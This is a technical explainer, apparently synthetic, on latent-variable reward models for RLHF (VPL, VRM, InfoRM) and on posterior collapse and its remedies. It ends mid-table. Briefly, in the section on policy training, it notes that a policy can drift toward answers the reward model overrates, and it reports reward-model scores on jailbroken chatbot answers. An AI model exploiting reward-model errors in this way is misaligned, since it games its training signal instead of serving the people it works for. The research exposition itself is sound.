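# How deep latent-variable models fail as parts of reward models

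## Where latent variables enter a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it to predict which of two outputs people prefer, then use its scores to train the system, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it. Some newer designs add a latent variable, an unobserved quantity z that the model infers from data. Depending on the design, z represents what a particular person wants, how a judge weighs competing objectives, or which features of an answer matter to people. The methods for inferring z come from variational autoencoders, which researchers have trained on images and text since the mid-2010s and whose faults they know well. The latent variable may carry no information, the inference may be poor, or the variable may represent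 something other than the preference the designers intended. All of these faults can in principle occur in reward models too, though the evidence on how often they do is uneven.

### Learning a reward from choices

A reward model learns from a large set of comparisons, in each of which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Nobody recorded a score, so the reward must be inferred from the choices alone.

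This requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, for prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

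If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction, so no amount of comparison data can determine where zero lies.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. With language models, developers usually take a pretrained model and replace the output layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number.

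The learned reward then serves as the goal for a second round of training. The system that produces the answers, called the policy and written $\pi$, learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions q and p, it is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from q. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. Here it keeps the policy near the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Otherwise the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates. Errors in the reward model matter more than errors in an ordinary classifier would, because the policy's training searches for high-scoring answers, whether or not they deserve their scores.

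### Two groups, one reward

The Bradley–Terry formula has no variable for the person choosing. As Liu and colleagues note, this amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple counterexample in which some users like detailed answers and others like concise ones.

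If each user follows their own taste 95% of the time, the reward gap between the detailed answer and the other one is about three points, positive for users who prefer detail and negative for the rest. When the two groups are equally large, the detailed answer wins half of all comparisons and the best-fitting shared gap is zero, so the model rates the answers as equally good although no user does. When 80% of users prefer detail, the detailed answer wins 77% of comparisons and the shared gap is about 1.2. That gap is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority, and a policy trained on it will favour detailed answers for everyone.

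People usually describe this as averaging, but the word hides what exactly the model averages. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked it out. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the choices without being an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They then proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, a shared Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count:

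$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a person drawn at random picks a over b. The Borda count is a voting rule, and it can disagree sharply with average utility. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units, yet it loses four comparisons out of five, so the shared reward ranks it lower. The choices record which answer each student preferred and leave out how much was at stake.

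Hidden context causes problems when people disagree systematically about particular answers, but random differences between people are fairly harmless. If hidden context only adds noise to each answer's utility, independently and with the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the shared reward ranks answers in the same order as average utility does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect on real annotations, using an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on all of it. Each model then scored pairs of answers, one safe and one "jailbroken", in which a chatbot had been tricked into complying with a harmful request. The helpfulness model scored the jailbroken answer higher for 52.4% of prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%,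 and the combined model for 25.1%.

Their remedy is to predict a spread of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. The spread reflects disagreement. By their measure, the observed text accounted for 89% of the variance in utility when they trained on helpfulness alone and 77% on harmlessness alone, but only 53% on the combined data. As Poddar and colleagues point out, however, a spread cannot predict the reward for a particular user. To do that, the model needs an input that differs from person to person.

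### A hidden variable and its training objective

The latent-variable remedy gives the reward a further argument. The formula stays the same, with $r(x,y,z)$ in place of $r(x,y)$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)$$

In the running example, z could be one number, positive for people who like detail and negative for people who like brevity. Nobody supplies that number, so the model must infer it from the person's choices, written D.

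Two distributions describe what the model knows about z. The prior, $p(z)$, applies before any choices come in and is usually a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The posterior, $p(z \mid D)$, applies afterwards. Bayes's rule connects them:

$$p(z \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid z)\, p(z)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

The numerator of the posterior $p(z \mid D) = p(D \mid z)\,p(z)/p(D)$ is easy to compute, since $p(D \mid z)$ is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities. The denominator $p(D)$ is the average of $p(D \mid z)$ over every possible $z$, and this integral has no closed form when it contains a neural network. Training should also maximise $p(D)$.

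Variational inference gets around the obstacle by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(z)$, typically a Gaussian with an adjustable mean and variance. The derivation, which Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, set out line by line, is short. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on z, averaging it over q changes nothing:

$$\log p(D) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p(D,z)}{p(z \mid D)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p(D,z)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid D)\big)$$

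The KL term is never negative, so the term before it can never exceed $\log p(D)$. That term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing $p(D,z)$ as $p(D \mid z)\,p(z)$ splits it into the form that people program:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The expected log-likelihood grows as z makes the choices more predictable, and the KL penalty grows as q moves away from the prior. Many implementations multiply the penalty by a KL weight, β. At β = 1 the objective is the ELBO, above 1 it is a looser bound, and below 1 it may not be a bound.

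It is easy to confuse the two KL divergences in this derivation. The divergence from q to the posterior measures how bad the inference is, and nobody can compute it directly. The divergence from q to the prior sits in the training objective and, for Gaussians, has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

Suppose the model places one user at a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a one-dimensional z. The penalty is about 2.3 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Raising the predicted probability of the correct outcome from 50% to 95% gains about 0.64 nats. So the latent has to improve four such predictions for this user before the total gain exceeds the penalty.

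The traditional way to choose a mean and variance for each person is to optimise them separately, by repeated gradient steps that each run back through the reward network. The alternative is to train one network, the encoder, that takes anyone's choices as input and outputs a mean and variance in a single pass. Researchers call this amortized inference because it spreads the computation for inference over the whole dataset. Adding a new user then takes little computation, but the shared encoder may do worse for a given person than separate optimisation would, and that loss is called the amortization gap.

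The reward decoder takes an answer and a latent z and returns a reward. It is trained together with the encoder. The program draws noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the encoder's outputs. This makes z a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so gradients can pass through the random draw to the encoder.

### Three places for a latent

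Designers have put latents in at least three places, and the differences affect which faults to expect.

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), Poddar and colleagues assign each person a latent variable, called a user latent. The model infers it from that person's past choices and uses it to adapt the reward to them.

A second design uses latent variables to model how a person judges an answer. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep reward models from relying on features that merely correlate with people's choices. It assumes that a human judge first decides what matters for a given prompt, such as safety for a risky request or helpfulness for a routine one, and then examines features of the answer such as coherence. The model has a latent variable for each step. The weights on the objectives are shares that add up to one, and they follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard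 choice for such shares. The features follow a Gaussian. The reward decoder combines the weights and features, and the ELBO has one penalty for the weights and one for the features of each answer in the pair. VRM also uses separate scores for each objective to steer the weights. However, the encoder computes the weights from the prompt alone, so two judges who weigh safety and helpfulness differently on the same prompt get identical weights. VRM as designed therefore does nothing for the users who disagree about detail.

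InfoRM shares that worry and attaches the latent to the answer. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, have a language model with an extra output layer compress each prompt and answer into a Gaussian code S, from which a small network computes the reward. Their objective is to maximise

$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

where X is the text, Y is the annotator's ranking, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the code should keep what predicts the ranking and drop the rest, such as an answer's length where length is beside the point. Neither term is computable directly, and the version that they train has the same shape as the ELBO: the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood minus β times the KL divergence of each answer's code from a Gaussian prior. In a later and fuller treatment, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025),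 in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also use the space of codes while training the policy, penalising answers whose codes lie far from those of the model's earlier answers.

| System | What the latent stands for | Encoder's input | What else the reward decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | One user's preferences | A few labelled pairs from that user | The prompt and answer in full |
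| VRM | Weights on objectives, plus features of the answer | The prompt for the weights; prompt and answer for the features | Nothing |
| InfoRM | The features of an answer that predict preference | The prompt and answer | Nothing |

The last column matters because it affects how easy it is to notice a latent that carries no information. In InfoRM, all information about the answer passes through the code. If the code carried none, every answer would get the same reward on average, and accuracy would be 50%, which is easy to notice. In VPL, the decoder receives the whole answer regardless, so a model whose latent carries nothing still performs about as well as a user-blind baseline (a reward model of the same size with no latent). On data where people mostly agree, that performance can look respectable. VRM falls between them, since its weights could become uninformative while the feature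 latent continues to predict choices.

### VPL step by step

Later work on user latents most often builds on or compares against VPL, so its version for language models is described in full below.

The method begins with a small set of labelled pairs from one user, called the context. Poddar and colleagues used between two and eight pairs in their larger experiments and compare them to a short survey that a new user fills in. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector, taken from the last token. The researchers compute these embeddings once and keep them frozen, because running eight pairs of full-length answers through the model at every training step would take a lot of compute.

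A small two-layer network, the pair encoder, then maps the two embeddings of each pair to one vector that represents the choice. A self-attention layer combines these vectors, weighting each based on the others, so the context can contain any number of pairs. Its output gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian over z. The latent is large, with 512 dimensions for the language model GPT-2 and 1,024 for Llama-2-7B.

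For a new prompt and answer, the program draws z from that Gaussian, appends it to the answer's embedding, and passes both to another small network, which returns the reward. On this side the language model does not stay frozen. It trains along with the rest through low-rank adaptation, a technique that adjusts a small number of added weights. With C for the context and β for the KL weight, the quantity to maximise is

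$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users, contexts and choices. For larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to show the model each choice four or eight times, with a different context from the same user each time.

This objective weighs the full penalty against the likelihood of a single choice, whereas the textbook ELBO weighs one penalty against the likelihood of all of a user's choices. At β = 1, the user from the earlier example would add a penalty of 2.3 nats for a log-likelihood gain of 0.64 nats.

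The published settings are far from a constant β = 1. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues cycled β between 0 and 1. They set it to 0.0001 on Pets, a synthetic dataset in which two kinds of user disagree about cats and dogs, and to 0 on UltraFeedback-P, where each simulated user ranks chatbot answers by a single criterion such as honesty. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty, so the objective no longer ties z to the prior or discourages the encoder from shrinking its variance toward zero. The network is then trained only to predict choices. It predicted them much better than a shared reward did on these simulated users, but the objective no longer justifies reading its latent as a calibrated measure of the model's uncertainty about a person.

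The last stage is the policy, which also takes z as an input. During training, the program draws z from the prior and rewards the policy according to $r(x,y,z)$, so one policy learns to handle every value of z. At deployment, a new user labels a few pairs, the encoder produces a z from them, and the policy acts on it. This works only if the encoder places real users where the prior has most of its mass, which the KL penalty encourages. Poddar and colleagues trained such policies in simulated mazes, on a robot arm and in household tasks. For language models, they trained only the reward model.

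They also found that rewards came out on very different scales for different values of z. To fix this, they replaced the raw reward with the probability, given z, that an output beats a sample of other outputs, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is again a Borda count, but computed for one kind of user instead of all users.

Later versions keep the same basic structure but change some components. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a reimplementation for general preference data that sets the variance to zero at evaluation, so that a user always gets the same reward for the same answer. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a variant that computes scores for options A and B from the two answers, then adds an adjustment that, in the formula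 as printed, depends on z but not on the answers. Unless the labels A and B have a fixed meaning, z could then express a user's habit of picking option A but not a preference for shorter answers.

### Three questions to ask of a latent

A decoder that has the whole answer can often predict choices tolerably without the latent z, and training may then settle on a solution in which z has no effect on the reward. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this outcome in VPL and suggests two causes: noisy feedback and hard-to-compress text make the latent unstable during training, and the prompt and answer already give the decoder enough information to fit the data. In the running example, a system advertised as personalized would give everyone the crowd's reward.

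A latent variable can strongly affect the reward and still be inferred wrongly for a particular person. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone who likes brevity labelled only two pairs and happened to pick the longer answer in both, even the exact posterior would favour longer answers, though with high uncertainty. The avoidable error is the gap between the encoder's output and the exact posterior, which matters most for people whose choices differ from those in the training data.

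The latent variable z may not represent what its designers think it does, because the objective only rewards z for helping to predict choices, and many different features can do that. Suppose that the users who like detail also tend to ask about programming. The encoder's input includes the text of the context pairs, so a latent that records "asks about programming" would predict their choices nearly as well as one that records "likes detail". A programmer who wants short answers would then get long ones, and good accuracy on further choices from the same population would not reveal the mistake.

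## Posterior collapse: why a reward model can ignore its latent

In posterior collapse, the inferred distribution of the latent is the same whatever the data, so the latent carries no information. Researchers described it in detail for text models in 2015 and have proposed several explanations since. Most of that work concerns models that generate sentences or images, whereas a reward model predicts choices between two answers. A single choice holds very little information, so collapse is more likely in a reward model than the older explanations alone would suggest.

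### What counts as collapse

Papers apply the term to three states of a model, which can occur separately.

In the strictest sense of posterior collapse, the exact posterior equals the prior, so $p(z \mid D) = p(z)$ for every user's choices D. By Bayes's rule, this happens exactly when $p(D \mid z)$ is the same for every z. The problem is then in the reward decoder, and even perfect inference would reveal nothing about the user. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) calls this "model collapse". This also happens when z raises or lowers the rewards of all answers by the same amount, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences.

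Most measurements are of the encoder instead. In what the same paper calls inference collapse, the encoder's output equals the prior, $q(z \mid D) = p(z)$, for every D. Each user then gets a random draw from the prior. The decoder may still respond to z, in which case the reward changes from draw to draw for reasons unrelated to the user. This rarely lasts, because a random input makes predictions worse and further training reduces its effect on the reward.

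The encoder can also give different users different, informative latents while the decoder ignores them. A substantial KL weight β makes this state unstable, because moving the encoder's output back to the prior would remove the penalty without reducing accuracy. When β is at or near zero, as in VPL's published settings for language models, the KL term barely pushes the encoder toward the prior, so the state can persist.

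The usual measure of collapse is the share of active units, which goes back to *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015). For a latent with d dimensions, where $\mu_j(D)$ is the mean that the encoder outputs for dimension j,

$$A_j = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mu_j(D)\big), \qquad \text{active units} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big|\{\, j : A_j > \delta \,\}\big|$$

The original threshold δ was 0.01. The researchers found that the exact value hardly mattered, because the values of $A_j$ fell into two widely separated clusters in every model they examined. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the measure to reward models with 1,024 latent dimensions, using a threshold of 0.005.

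If the encoder gives half the users a mean of +1 and half a mean of −1 on some dimension, $A_j$ is 1 and the dimension counts as active. If the means are +0.05 and −0.05, $A_j$ is 0.0025 and the dimension counts as inactive. At β = 1 that classification is sensible, because the penalty keeps the standard deviation near 1 unless the dimension is useful, so the two groups overlap almost completely. With β near zero, the encoder could combine those means with a standard deviation of 0.001, which would make the groups perfectly separable on a dimension that counts as inactive.

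The measure can also err in the other direction, because it depends only on the encoder. A more direct check is to replace a user's z with random noise from the prior and see whether predictions of that user's choices get worse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* makes this comparison during training.

| State | KL penalty | Active units | Do predictions get worse with a random z? |
|---|---|---|---|
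| Exact posterior and encoder output both equal the prior | Zero | None | No |
| Encoder output equals the prior, decoder still responds to z | Zero | None | No, since z is random already |
| Encoder informative, decoder ignores z | Above zero | Possibly many | No |
| Working latent | Above zero | At least some | Yes |

### Explanations from text and image models

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues attributed the collapse to the strength of the decoder. Their model predicted each word of a sentence from the words before it and from z, which they hoped would capture style and topic. In nearly all training runs, the encoder's output settled at the prior. A decoder that receives the preceding words can model sentences well without z, and it is easier to train than the encoder, so it fits the data first, and then almost no gradient reaches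 the encoder.

"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" tested the role of the decoder on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, scoring models by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). A plain language model scored 100. The latent-variable model scored 101, of which 2 was the KL penalty, and it needed special training measures to keep the penalty even that high. When the preceding words were removed from the decoder's input, the plain model's score worsened to 135, while the latent-variable model scored 125 with a KL penalty of 15. The latent therefore carried more information when the decoder could not see the preceding words.

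One might conclude that better optimisation would solve the problem. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that it often would not. For an observation x, such as a sentence, the negative ELBO averaged over the data is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)\big]$$

If the decoder can match the data distribution without z, the left-hand term is already at its minimum. Using z generally increases the right-hand term, because a Gaussian encoder rarely matches the exact posterior. If the decoder ignores z, the exact posterior is the prior, which the encoder can match perfectly, so collapse is the global optimum. More generally, z encodes only what the decoder cannot model by itself.

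A word-by-word decoder can in principle represent any distribution over sentences without a latent, but a reward decoder receives only the prompt and the answers, which do not normally identify the person choosing. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* suggests that VPL's decoder can work without z. This is plausible for pairs on which people agree, but on disputed pairs z can still explain why users choose differently.

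Collapse can also happen when it is not the optimum. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) traces it to the early stages of training. The exact posterior changes with every decoder update and the encoder fails to keep up, so samples of z are of little use and the decoder learns to predict without them. Two findings support this account. The encoder's output reaches the prior long before the exact posterior does. Also, giving the encoder many extra updates before each decoder update while it lags behind can prevent collapse, with no change to the model or the objective. If collapse had been the best solution for those models, the extra encoder updates should not have prevented it.

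Collapse may also occur because the likelihood itself has bad local maxima, whatever inference method one uses. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies variational autoencoders with linear networks, which correspond to probabilistic principal component analysis. The likelihood in this linear case can have local maxima at which some latent dimensions do nothing, and the paper proves that the ELBO adds no further ones. The best fit uses a latent dimension only for a direction in which the data vary by more than the assumed noise. Lucas and colleagues found that the linear analysis also predicted the behaviour of deep networks with Gaussian observations. Choices are binary, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but noisy choices probably also make a weak preference harder to pick up.

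*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent is non-identifiable at the fitted parameters, meaning that every value of z gives the data the same likelihood. The proof applies Bayes's rule twice. Latent identifiability is a weaker requirement than model identifiability, under which the data must determine the network's parameters as well as z, so a model can lack model identifiability without collapsing. The theorem implies that a more accurate inference method cannot prevent collapse once the latent is non-identifiable. It does not explain why training produces a non-identifiable latent, and it does not cover cases where the encoder has collapsed but the decoder still responds to z.

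Later researchers have mostly kept all of these explanations and stopped looking for a single cause. Kim and colleagues present both the global-optimum argument and remedies that target the optimisation. In *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022) list local optima, the objective, a poorly constrained variance and a lagging encoder as possible causes, without choosing between them.

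Their case is close to reward modelling because their latent represented a reward function. They trained simulated robots on tasks that differed in how much weight the reward gave to components such as reaching a target or keeping away from people. An encoder inferred a latent from a robot's recent experience, including the rewards it had received, and the policy took that latent as input. In an example with three weights and three latent dimensions, only one dimension carried any information, and the policy did worse than one that received the true weights. They identified the collapsed dimensions by computing the KL divergence for each dimension. Adding a layer that expanded the latent into more features before it reached the policy recovered some of the lost performance. This encoder learned from actual rewards, which are more informative than choices.

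### Why preference data invite collapse

How much can a latent improve the prediction of one choice? Let X be a prompt with two answers, Y the user's choice between them, and D the earlier choices from which the encoder infers z. Suppose that the decoder is ideal, so that it predicts Y as well as X and z allow. Compared with an ideal user-blind decoder, it raises the expected log-likelihood by the mutual information between Y and z given X, written $I(Y; z \mid X)$. This gain has an upper limit:

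$$I(Y; z \mid X) \;\le\; I(z; D) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z)\big)\big]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the encoder computes z from D and random noise. Anything that z reveals about the new choice must come from what z retains of D. The right-hand inequality holds because the expected penalty can be split into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z)\big)\big] = I(z; D) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

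where $\bar q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's output over all users. The last term is never negative.

The expected gain on one choice can therefore never exceed the expected KL penalty. VPL applies the full penalty to every predicted choice, so at β = 1 the net benefit of an informative latent is at most zero and usually negative. A collapsed latent has a net benefit of zero, which makes collapse optimal however much users disagree. Poddar and colleagues show the model each choice several times with different contexts, but this does not change the result because each repetition adds its own penalty.

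This is the argument of Chen and colleagues in another form. A strong user-blind decoder cannot represent the pattern across one person's choices, but it can represent the overall probability of any single choice, and VPL's objective is a bound on the probability of a single choice. (A Bradley–Terry decoder is not quite ideal. The pooled choices of two groups may not fit the formula for any shared reward, and z could recover a little likelihood by correcting for that.)

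Suppose half of the users like detailed answers and half like concise ones. The two groups agree on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, someone who knew a user's type could predict the choice with 90% accuracy, and someone who did not could only guess.

Uncertainty about a fair guess is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Uncertainty about an outcome with 90% probability is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

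Knowing the user's type therefore improves the expected log-likelihood by 0.368 nats on a disputed pair and by nothing on the others, an average of 0.074 nats per pair. Encoding which of two equally common types a user belongs to requires an average KL term of at least 0.693 nats. A Gaussian encoder needs somewhat more. Means of +0.9 and −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4 separate the types almost completely and give a KL term of 0.90 nats.

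At β = 1 with one penalty per choice, the model would so incur a penalty of at least 0.693 nats to gain 0.074. The penalty equals the gain when β is 0.074/0.693, or about 0.11. A vaguer latent, which only shifts the odds between the two types, has a slightly better ratio of gain to penalty, so it could still carry some information up to a β of about 0.13. Above that, complete collapse is the best solution.

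The textbook ELBO applies a single penalty per user. Under this objective, a latent that identifies the user's type with certainty is an improvement once the user has made about ten choices. With fewer choices, an exact posterior, which is only as confident as the choices warrant, would still do slightly better than a collapsed one. But with two choices the improvement is less than 0.01 nats per user, which training could easily fail to find.

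These thresholds depend heavily on how often people disagree. If the two types disagree on only 5% of pairs, the break-even β falls to about 0.027, or 38 choices per user. The size of the minority has less effect than one might expect, because when the minority is smaller, the latent gains less on average but the type also takes less information to encode. If only 10% of users like concise answers, the gain is 0.029 nats per pair and the type takes 0.325 nats to encode, so the break-even β is about 0.09. The practical danger for a small minority is that other sources of error can hide the small total gain from serving it.

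When users do not disagree, using the latent gains nothing, so ignoring it is correct. Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on data from a single simulated type of user, who always preferred the more honest answer. It predicted 77.16% of choices correctly, against 77.04% for an ordinary reward model. A low number of active units is therefore a fault only if users disagree.

The information argument does not explain every collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* reports collapsed VPL models at KL weights of 0.00003 and below, thousands of times smaller than the break-even value in the example. At such a weight, encoding a user's type would add only about 0.00002 nats to the loss, so the penalty is very unlikely to have caused the collapse in those runs. The remaining explanations concern training, such as a lagging encoder or a preference that is hard to extract from noisy choices between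 long texts.

### Remedies and their costs

**KL annealing.** Bowman and colleagues started training with a KL weight of zero and gradually raised it to 1. In a typical run, the KL divergence jumped while the penalty was absent, fell sharply as the weight rose, and then slowly recovered as the model learned a more efficient code. *Russian Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a cyclical version that resets the weight to zero several times, so each cycle starts from the informative latents of the previous one.

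Annealing the KL weight helps if collapse comes from a lagging encoder, because it gives the encoder time to learn something before the decoder has fitted the data without it. But annealing doesn't change the final objective. If the weight ends at 1 and there is one KL penalty per predicted choice, collapse is still the best solution. Annealing can then only delay collapse, though stopping training early may avoid it.

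A small constant weight on the KL term does change the objective, but it can make the model behave much like an ordinary autoencoder. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports that with a weight of 0.001, this happened and the model reproduced sentences well but had no usable distribution over z. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) describes how the decoder ignores z when the weight is too large and the encoder becomes nearly deterministic when it is too small.

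For a reward model, a mismatch between the prior and real users' latents becomes a problem when someone trains a policy on latents drawn from the prior, as VPL does.

**Free bits.** This method exempts a fixed amount of information from the penalty. In a common version, the objective replaces the KL divergence with

$$\sum_j \max(\lambda, \mathrm{KL}_j)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the divergence in dimension j and λ is the allowance. Below λ, reducing the divergence brings no benefit, so the encoder has no reason to return to the prior. In the example with two types, an allowance of about 0.7 nats in total would in principle cover the whole cost of encoding the type. Chen and colleagues point out that free bits both smooth the optimisation and offset some of the loss from an inexact posterior.

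λ is hard to choose because we don't know in advance how much there is to learn about a user. An allowance of only 0.01 nats on each of 1,024 dimensions adds up to about 10 nats, enough in principle to distinguish 28,000 users. The model may use that capacity to encode the topics of the context pairs, or anything else that happens to help on the training data.

**Weaker decoders.** Bowman and colleagues also replaced some of the preceding words in the decoder's input with a blank token, which forces the model to rely more on z. Others have used decoders with a simpler architecture. For images, Chen and colleagues restricted the decoder's input to a small window around each pixel, so that it could model texture by itself but needed z for the overall shape.

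Weakening the decoder can hurt performance substantially. On the Penn Treebank, removing the preceding words from the decoder's input worsened the latent-variable model's score from 101 to 125. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) objects that this approach gives up much of the benefit of powerful decoders.

The remedy suits user latents even less well. In a text autoencoder, the encoder reads the whole sentence, so z can replace the words that the decoder no longer receives. A user latent comes from past choices and contains nothing about the new answer, so if the reward decoder receives only part of that answer, z cannot supply the rest, and the rewards become less accurate for everyone. A selective version would have to weaken the decoder's ability to predict choices without z only where users disagree, and nobody knows in advance where that is.

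**Posteriors with a minimum rate.** Some models prevent the KL divergence from reaching zero. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder* describes one option, von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are bell-shaped distributions on the surface of a sphere. If their concentration is fixed, their KL divergence from a uniform prior is constant, so annealing is unnecessary.

A fixed concentration gives every user an equally sharp posterior, whether they gave two contradictory answers or eight consistent ones. That would rule out one of VPL's better features, which is using the uncertainty in z to choose which pairs to show a new user. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance this way with half as many questions. A constant KL divergence also does not guarantee that the decoder uses z, so the penalty no longer indicates whether the latent works.

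*Lagging Inference Networks* gives the encoder extra updates, which address its lag directly without changing the objective. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network* criticises this method for taking far longer than ordinary training. VPL's encoder is small and works on precomputed embeddings, so the extra updates might be practical for VPL. They would not help where the objective favours collapse.

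**Auxiliary targets.** *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* keeps the powerful decoder and adds a second target that the model must reconstruct from z without that decoder's help. The latent then has to contain at least the information this target requires. A reward model could use a user's stated priorities in the same way, for example by training the model to predict from z whether the person said they wanted short answers. This would require collecting those statements, and the latent would be only as accurate as people's descriptions of what they like.

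## Posterior collapse measured in personalised reward models

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues reported that VPL predicted simulated users' choices far better than a baseline that did not distinguish between users. Two years later, Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim trained VPL on datasets with the same names and found that its latent often carried no information. They say in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they were the first to report posterior collapse in preference learning. Most of the measurements below are theirs, and all of the users are simulated.

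### VPL's original results

Poddar and colleagues built the Pets dataset as an easy test. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and two types of simulated user chose between sentences according to a fixed ranking of the animals. Both types ranked birds first and rabbits last, and they disagreed only on whether dogs ranked above cats, which is one of the six possible pairings. The contexts contained only dog–cat pairs, so a single pair was enough to identify the user's type.

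With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL predicted every choice correctly. The user-blind baseline reached 63.27% on a version of the data with only dog–cat pairs and 94.92% on the full version, where most pairs are uncontroversial.

UltraFeedback-P is a harder dataset that reuses about 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user picks the answer with the higher score on one criterion. The two-type version has one type of user for helpfulness and one for honesty, and the four-type version has one for each criterion.

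Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 pairs with a label from each user. For the four-type version, they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed and then removed each user's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per user.

| Data | Base model | User-blind baseline | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
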